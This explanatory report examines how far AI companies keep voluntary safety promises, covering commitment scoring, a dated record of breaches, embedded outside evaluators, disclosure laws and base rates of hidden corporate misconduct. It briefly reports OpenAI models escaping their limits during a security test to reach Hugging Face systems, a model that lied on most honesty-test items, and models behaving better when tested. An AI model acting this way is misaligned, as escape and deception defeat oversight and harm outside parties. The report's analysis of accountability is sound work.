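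How easily anyone would notice a breach depends mostly on what the company promised to do:

| Kind of promise | Examples | Who would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | A safety framework by a certain date, a safety report for each new model | Anyone |
| Give outsiders access before release | Letting a government institute test a model | The testers, who may not be free to say |
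| Act in a certain way internally | Reserving computing power for safety, guarding against theft, stopping at a risk threshold | Usually only staff |

### How companies scored on the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 to show that it met the indicator; leaks and news reports didn't count.

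The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 39%.

| Indicator | Companies with a point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
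| Reports what its models shouldn't be used for | 15 |
| Shares safety information with other companies | 7 |
| Shares non-public safety information with a government | 2 |
| Tests its models for every risk the commitments list | 2 |
| Helps citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company described its models' abilities, which is also good advertising. Fewer did things that bring in no customers.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The 16 companies averaged 17% across three indicators, and 11 got zero. OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Microsoft each got two of the three available points.

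A score of zero here may reflect secrecy rather than a broken promise. The companies promised to protect the weights but didn't promise to explain how, and an explanation could help a thief. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged them to publish anything. Some of the 11 companies largely don't develop models themselves. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators publicly, so the others could probably disclose more. That is a fair criticism of their openness, but the 17% figure doesn't measure how good their security is.

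The scores can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, but many got those points automatically because they don't make models that generate either. The seven that do averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for good steps even when a company's other actions undercut them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

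Vague wording made the scoring harder. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, compared with the roughly 50% expected from coin tosses.

The commitment to reward outsiders who find flaws left much room for interpretation. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, reported that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models. Yet Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks on that commitment. OpenAI may have widened the programme by then, or the two assessments may have used different standards. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks the companies, told Transformer that even a programme with many exclusions arguably complies.

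The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed what companies did. A company can meet a promise by doing what it would have done anyway, as with the chemical industry's code.

### A dated record

Following individual promises over time shows more clearly what companies did when a promise became inconvenient. In this table, "revised" means the company changed the promise before having to act on it.

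| Promise | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a fifth of its computing power for safety research (July 2023) | Insiders say the safety team never got it; OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 | Probably broken |
| Anthropic: test models every three months (2023) | Anthropic reported in October 2024 that one round was three days late | Late |
| xAI: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Draft in February, full version in August | Late |
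| Google: publish safety reports for major new models | Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March 2025, the full report in late June | Late |
| xAI: disclose models' abilities and inappropriate uses | Grok 4 came out in July 2025 without a safety report | Late or broken |
| xAI: don't release models that lie too often on a test (August 2025) | It released one over the limit a week later | Broken, though xAI disagrees |
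| Anthropic: protect model weights from some kinds of insider | Narrowed in May 2025, the month the standard took effect | Revised |
| Anthropic: report on the risk of sabotage by new models | Published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 | Kept |
| OpenAI: add safeguards for models with high hacking ability | Released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without some of them, critics say | Disputed |
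| Google: evaluate models again after large improvements | Upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, citing tests of an earlier model | Disputed |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Dropped in February 2026 | Revised |
| Anthropic: build a better way to find flaws in its safeguards by January 2027 | Reported complete in October 2026 | Kept early, by its own assessment |
| Anthropic: let outside evaluators work inside the company (September 2026) | Under way by November 2026 | Kept |

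### Late safety documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without any information about safety testing, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Nine days later, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release "experimental". Fortune (2025) reported that critics believed Google had violated its promises to the White House and at an international summit. Google then published a six-page summary, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called "meager". A longer report appeared in late June, three months after the release.

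Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate". That August, British lawmakers accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. But the institute reportedly had no access before the release, so its tests could not have helped Google decide whether the model was safe to release.

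Google can reasonably argue that it didn't break the wording of its promise. It promised to publish reports on new models and disclose what they could do, but the relevant passages don't require it to do so on the day of release. Still, by late June people had been using the model for three months, and a safety report that late can't inform the decision to release a model or warn its first users.

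xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was late with its whole framework. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish theirs by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of them had fallen short of some part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). xAI had an eight-page draft by then, but it missed a deadline it had set itself for the final version, as 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* relates. The fuller version arrived in August.

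In July 2025 xAI also released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers usually provide. Fortune (2025) noted that xAI had never signed the White House commitments but had promised in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and inappropriate uses. A missing report can therefore break different promises, or none, depending on what the company signed.

### Thresholds that companies apply to themselves

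xAI committed the clearest breach in the table. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's tracking. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time.

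Most thresholds are less precise, which gives companies more room to argue. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" ability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework, this should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing its own goals. OpenAI responded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous.

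Google's dispute is about what counts as a new model. Its framework requires fresh evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document, and Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on that newer model. If so, Google published the evaluation a week late but may not have skipped any testing.

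The Midas Project looks for violations, so its interpretations are likely to be unfavourable to the companies. But even if its interpretations are wrong, the basic problem remains that in each case the company wrote the rule, measured its own model and decided whether the rule applied.

According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could force a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe Anthropic's judgements were unreasonable, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether they were.

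### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it then had to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Half a dozen people told Fortune (2024) that the team responsible, Superalignment, never received that share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after making the promise.

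The promise was hard to check because nobody outside OpenAI knew what it meant. One source quoted by Quartz said OpenAI hadn't made clear whether the team would get 20% every year for four years or 5% a year. In a later letter, OpenAI described the promise as covering AI safety research in general, so it could also count other teams' work.

A New Yorker investigation put the team's share of OpenAI's computing power at 1% to 2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That is well below the 5% that even a lenient reading of the promise required in the first year. The comparison is rough, because the promise referred to the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. If its total had tripled since then, 2% of the new total would equal 6% of the old one.

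OpenAI probably broke the promise, at least as the team understood it. But the evidence comes almost entirely from anonymous insiders, and it became public only after the team had fallen apart. If its members had stayed and kept quiet, outsiders would probably still not know.

### Promises that changed before they applied

Anthropic's original framework, from September 2023, contained perhaps the most demanding promise any AI company had made. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause the development and deployment of its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. The third version of the framework, from February 2026, dropped that promise.

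Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for rewriting its safety policy. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking other companies to act too. Governments had been slow to regulate. The safeguards needed at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic says it could have defined them so that compliance was easy, but that this would have defeated their purpose. It chose instead to rewrite the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and its detailed safety goals are now "nonbinding but publicly-declared". In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

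Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. That charge is hard to support from the text of the Seoul commitments (ETO AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), which lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, as Anthropic did. The critics still have a point, because a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company's business. Withdrawing the promise at that point may be allowed, but it removes the protection people wanted from it.

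The old policy did affect Anthropic's conduct at lower levels of danger. In May 2025 the company switched on stricter safeguards for some models, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It says the policy pushed it to develop them. But that month it also narrowed the security standard that was about to take effect. The standard already didn't require protection against theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the new wording extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders.

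By December 2026, the framework had gone through nine versions in just over three years, according to Anthropic's policy page (2026). Some changes only clarified the text, but others moved the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new definitions for when AI can automate AI research and when it can help develop novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, so outsiders can see what changed, but they can't see how close a model was to the old threshold when the company replaced it.

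### Lapses that companies reported themselves

Some breaches are public only because the company disclosed them. Anthropic (2026) lists several in its policy log from the first year of its framework. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, so they could have made the model look safer than it was. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It also changed some of the rules it had broken, for example extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

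OpenAI (2026) disclosed a far more serious failure on 21 July. During a security test, its models had broken out of their limits and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to help investigate. This would have been hard for OpenAI to keep quiet, because another company was a victim. Anthropic's admission of its three-day delay is better evidence of candour, because nobody else was likely to discover the delay, but Anthropic also had very little to lose by admitting it.

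### Promises kept, and precautions that cost something

Anthropic has kept several promises to publish. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for each future model that was clearly more capable, and it published the first, for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. It also set a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build a method for finding flaws in its safeguards that would match its hundreds of outside testers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished the method in October 2026. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding when it set the goal, and it judged the result itself.

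Publishing a report costs a company little compared with delaying a model. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In mid-August the company was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026).

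OpenAI had also found early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical" hacking ability, a threshold in its framework. After that assessment, on 7 August, it extended its monitoring of the model and kept several Astra projects on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. Of the cases in the record, this is the closest to a company stopping at a threshold. But OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing breach, so it might have paused even without a framework.

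*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a longer delay, which Anthropic announced on 30 November. The company put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (Slashdot, 2026) notes that the effective delay is somewhat shorter than six weeks, because smaller-scale research continued and will recover some of the lost time.

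The delay is evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifice for safety when nothing obliges it to. It doesn't count as a promise kept, because nine months earlier the company had dropped its commitment to pause. Outsiders also have little way of checking when the training would otherwise have started.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't. Amodei's essay also makes a new promise that will be hard to check. After training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable.

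### Why the record can't give a breach rate

Three of the 13 promises in the table were clearly kept, but 23% is not a reliable estimate of how often companies keep their promises, because the table covers only conduct that became public. Anyone can notice a missing report, but outsiders may never learn that a company has let its security slip. The table includes cases about internal conduct only because staff talked or the company published something. If companies break hidden promises more often than visible ones, the table makes their record look better than it is.

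Selection by outsiders biases the sample in the other direction, toward broken promises. Watchdogs and journalists look for failures, and few would write about a safety report that arrived on time. Companies that publish more about themselves also give critics more material. Six of the 13 promises are Anthropic's, partly because it keeps a public log of its changes and lapses. Those six include all three promises that were clearly kept.

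There is no natural way to count promises either. The White House commitments could be counted as eight promises or 30, and 16 companies each made them. The share of promises kept would also depend on whether a revised promise counts as kept, broken or neither.

Nothing comparable to Arthur Andersen's collapse has happened to AI companies, so the number of hidden breaches remains unknown.

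## Who can check AI companies from outside today?

A few evaluation groups now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but only because the companies invited them. State laws in America require AI companies to publish safety policies and report serious incidents, but don't give anyone the right to inspect them on site. The European Commission can examine models itself, and since August 2026 it can fine a company that refuses.

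Five questions help compare these arrangements: who picks the checker, who pays it, what it can see, what it may publish, and what happens after a bad finding. In the Gujarat experiment, changing several of these conditions made dishonest auditors mostly honest.

### Why evaluators wanted to get inside

Most outside testing used to happen just before a model's release. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of abilities such as hacking, deceiving overseers and working alone for long periods.

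Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, also points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. Apollo has an interest in concluding that evaluators should be embedded, because it wants to do more of this work, but the Hugging Face example is hard to dispute.

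METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate that breach, had already tried a broader review. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies had to approve what METR disclosed. METR says they removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

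### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic went further in October 2026. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

Anthropic chose METR but doesn't pay it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. The lack of payment removes the financial incentive that corrupted Gujarat's auditors. METR still needs Anthropic's goodwill, because it can't assess Anthropic's models without access.

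METR will publish its own findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and weaker rights to publish.

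Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. METR has similar access, but bank examiners report to an authority that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish its findings and hope that Anthropic, its customers or a government reacts.

### METR's review of the August risk report

METR's best-known judgement on Anthropic predates this arrangement. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risk of catastrophe from its models. In it, the company raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

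In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it but did neither, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments.

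Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Some examples in the internal version of the report made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

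The review was harsh for one that Anthropic could have blocked, so the veto evidently didn't stop METR from criticising the company. The review is much weaker evidence about vetoes in general, because the public doesn't see the reviews that companies block.

A reviewer who sees only a report can also learn only what the company already knows. According to the same commentary, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in one of its automated filters for chemical and biological risks. A reviewer with access to the systems might have found the gap during those months, but one reading only Anthropic's paperwork would have had little chance of finding it.

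### Better access, but less to show for it

METR had much better access for its next assessment, but the public saw much less of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

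For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. That right was far broader than the categories it had described three weeks earlier, perhaps because the two sides had agreed on the terms before the new arrangement began.

The access did reveal a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the factor might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

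The public wording wasn't false, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the difference between the wording and the estimate could matter under the company's own rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders could hardly have challenged Anthropic on this without access to the private figures.

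The missing evidence soon led to a dispute with the British Parliament. In late November, the House of Commons committee that covers business and technology asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, on the grounds that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne argued that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for the report on those terms by 11 December.

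Byrne has the better argument, at least on the reason Anthropic gave. A confidential copy could leak, but it would be much less risky than publication.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four groups, each with a set task:

- Apollo Research is to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months.
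- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Within that run, it sets its own priorities.
- Transluce, which builds tools for studying AI behaviour, is to check how well OpenAI's own tests pick up deception, manipulation and gaming of a task's scoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site.
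- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

OpenAI picked all four. METR is again unpaid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which, if true, would raise doubts about Goodfire's independence as an auditor.

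The assessors may publish, but OpenAI can ask them to delay publication or remove confidential information. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, which are the clearest. Under them, OpenAI can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to leave out the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how much the omission weakens the conclusion.

Another rule limits what Apollo can publish about what employees say. If an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had skipped a safety test, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over one of the best sources of information about misconduct, since employees exposed more of the accounting frauds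 described earlier than auditors did.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but he says the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. He seems right, because an evaluator who has only a few weeks and may look only at agreed material can check a claim but can't examine a part of the company that nobody thought to include.

### The White House accord

OpenAI presents these agreements as a way of meeting the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

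1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

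The auditors have no deadline, so outsiders will be able to tell in January whether a company has hired one, but may not learn for a long time whether the auditor found anything. The four layers also don't require anyone to publish the findings, so a board committee could receive a damning report and keep it private.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The task force has been firmer about accidents. It told companies to disclose incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A government can put pressure on a company without a specific law, so the accord may have more force than its text suggests.

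| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the checker | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| Who pays | METR takes no fee | METR takes no fee; Goodfire resembles a contractor | Presumably each company |
| What it can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Material relevant to an agreed task | Whatever the company agrees to show |
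| What it may publish | Its findings, minus some categories of information | Its findings, after OpenAI's requests for removals or delays | No duty to publish |
| What follows from a bad finding | Publicity | Publicity | The board committee is meant to get it fixed |

### What the law requires

Laws now back some of these promises, mostly by requiring disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and develop the models trained with the most computing power. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

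SB 53 also makes part of a voluntary framework legally binding. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. A dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where critics thought OpenAI had ignored its own rule, could now end up in court. But a company can still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

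Nobody inspects the companies under SB 53. They have to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The state relies on published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers. The law bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it protects only staff whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. Unlike the False Claims Act, it doesn't give whistleblowers a share of any penalty.

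New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and puts extra duties on companies that make the most powerful ones. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but the law applies either way. The code calls for independent outside evaluators as well as internal tests, unless the model is similar to one that has already proved safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

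If the documents a company hands over aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a dangerous model or order the company to withdraw it. This is the only arrangement here in which someone other than the company can choose who checks the model and require the company to give them access.

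| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | Optional | Optional | Expected under the code, with exceptions |
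| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $900 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California.

These laws have almost no enforcement history to judge them by. New York's law does not apply yet, the Commission has been able to fine model developers for only four months, and California's is less than a year old.

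### Proposals for better audits

Most of the recent proposals would give outsiders deeper and more regular access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends that companies start hosting outside evaluators immediately. The evaluators should first examine how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. GovAI wants the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. OpenAI's six-week and four-month pilots are a start, but they fall short of continuous assessment.

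Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising each audit around specific claims. The developer states what it believes about its model's safety, and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove it. One of the claims Apollo will test at OpenAI is that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. Specific claims make it harder for a company to resort to vague wording later, but problems that no claim covers may go unexamined. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

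Companies' most direct objection is secrecy. Some safety evidence would also help competitors or criminals, so companies can't publish all of it. Giving evaluators deep access is a reasonable answer, but the public then has to trust the evaluators instead of the company. A second body, such as a regulator or a parliamentary committee, could check the evaluators' work without publishing anything.

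The fees are probably a smaller obstacle. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI amounts to two years of one person's work, which even at $1 million a year would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The harder problem is who should pay. Evaluators who refuse companies' fees to stay independent, as METR does, can grow only as fast as their donations. A central fund like the one in Gujarat could pay evaluators without making them depend on the company they assess.

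Few people understand these systems, they tend to know each other, and money can't quickly produce more of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. He says an accountant with ties that close would probably have to step aside.

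Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic gave up its veto, and METR's reviews since then have been more critical than one would expect from his argument. But his point about staffing has become more pressing, because six companies now need an outside auditor by the end of December and METR is already working at two of them.

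## How far can AI companies' unchecked promises be trusted?

A safety promise deserves little trust if keeping it is expensive and nobody outside the company can check it. That holds even if nobody has caught the company breaking one, because most hidden misconduct is never discovered. Past corporate misconduct suggests which promises are most at risk of being broken, but we can't use it to estimate how often AI companies break such promises.

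### What a clean record proves

Take 1,000 large companies and the accounting-fraud estimates from the Andersen experiment. About 100 of the companies are committing fraud, and outsiders eventually catch a third of those, or 33. That leaves 967 companies with clean records, of which 67 are guilty. The chance that a company with a clean record is committing fraud is therefore 67 ÷ 967, or 6.9%. In general, if a share v of companies are in breach and a share d of breaches come to light,

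**chance that a company with a clean record is in breach = v(1 − d) ÷ (1 − vd)**

Karpoff and colleagues estimate that 22.9% of companies paid foreign bribes (v). The authorities had caught 6.4% of the companies classed as bribers. Using that share as d, the chance that a company with no bribery case had paid bribes is 21.8%. In their summary, however, Karpoff and colleagues describe the 6.4% as a yearly chance of being caught. If so, d would be about 28% for a five-year scheme, and the chance would be 17.6%. Either way, learning that a company had never faced a bribery case would have only modestly lowered the odds that it had paid bribes.

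These figures illustrate how weak the evidence of a clean record can be. They are not estimates for AI companies, whose v and d nobody knows. But the formula works for any starting estimate:

| Starting estimate of a breach | If 6.4% of breaches come to light | If a third do | If 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.4% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 48% | 40% | 9% |

Someone who begins by distrusting a company should still distrust it after years without a scandal, unless breaches of that kind usually come out.

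The formula also works only if outsiders have had enough time to expose misconduct. They may take three years to expose a fraud that is under way today, so a company that looks clean now still has close to the full 10% chance of committing fraud. The bribery figure covers companies that paid bribes during at least one five-year period between 1978 and 2010, so it doesn't give the chance that a company is paying bribes now. AI companies made their first promises to the White House in July 2023, so even the oldest track records on these promises are short.

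### Broken climate promises

Most AI safety promises are voluntary. In that respect, corporate targets for cutting carbon emissions are a closer comparison than fraud and bribery, which are crimes. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed up 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. They found that 88 had missed their targets and that the targets of another 320 had "disappeared", with no public report of the outcome.

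Missing a target had almost no consequences. The press covered only three of the 88 failures, and a summary by Lu (2025) reports no significant reaction from investors and no significant change in the companies' environmental scores.

The companies that disclosed no result had probably done much worse than those that did. About 12% of the companies that disclosed a result had failed, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The researchers also checked 117 of the targets with no disclosed result, all for cuts in absolute emissions, and found that 63% of those companies would have missed them. If the same was true of all 320 companies that disclosed no result, about 200 failures went unreported. The real failure rate would then be about 28%, and fewer than a third of the failures would have been public.

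A company that promised to report a result and then says nothing deserves more suspicion than one that has simply avoided scandal. But most safety work is harder to measure than emissions, so AI companies' silence might be harder to interpret.

### Which past misconduct is comparable?

Accounting fraud and pollution lead to very different predictions about whether AI companies will keep unchecked promises, because a company caught cheating its investors loses far more than one caught harming its neighbours.

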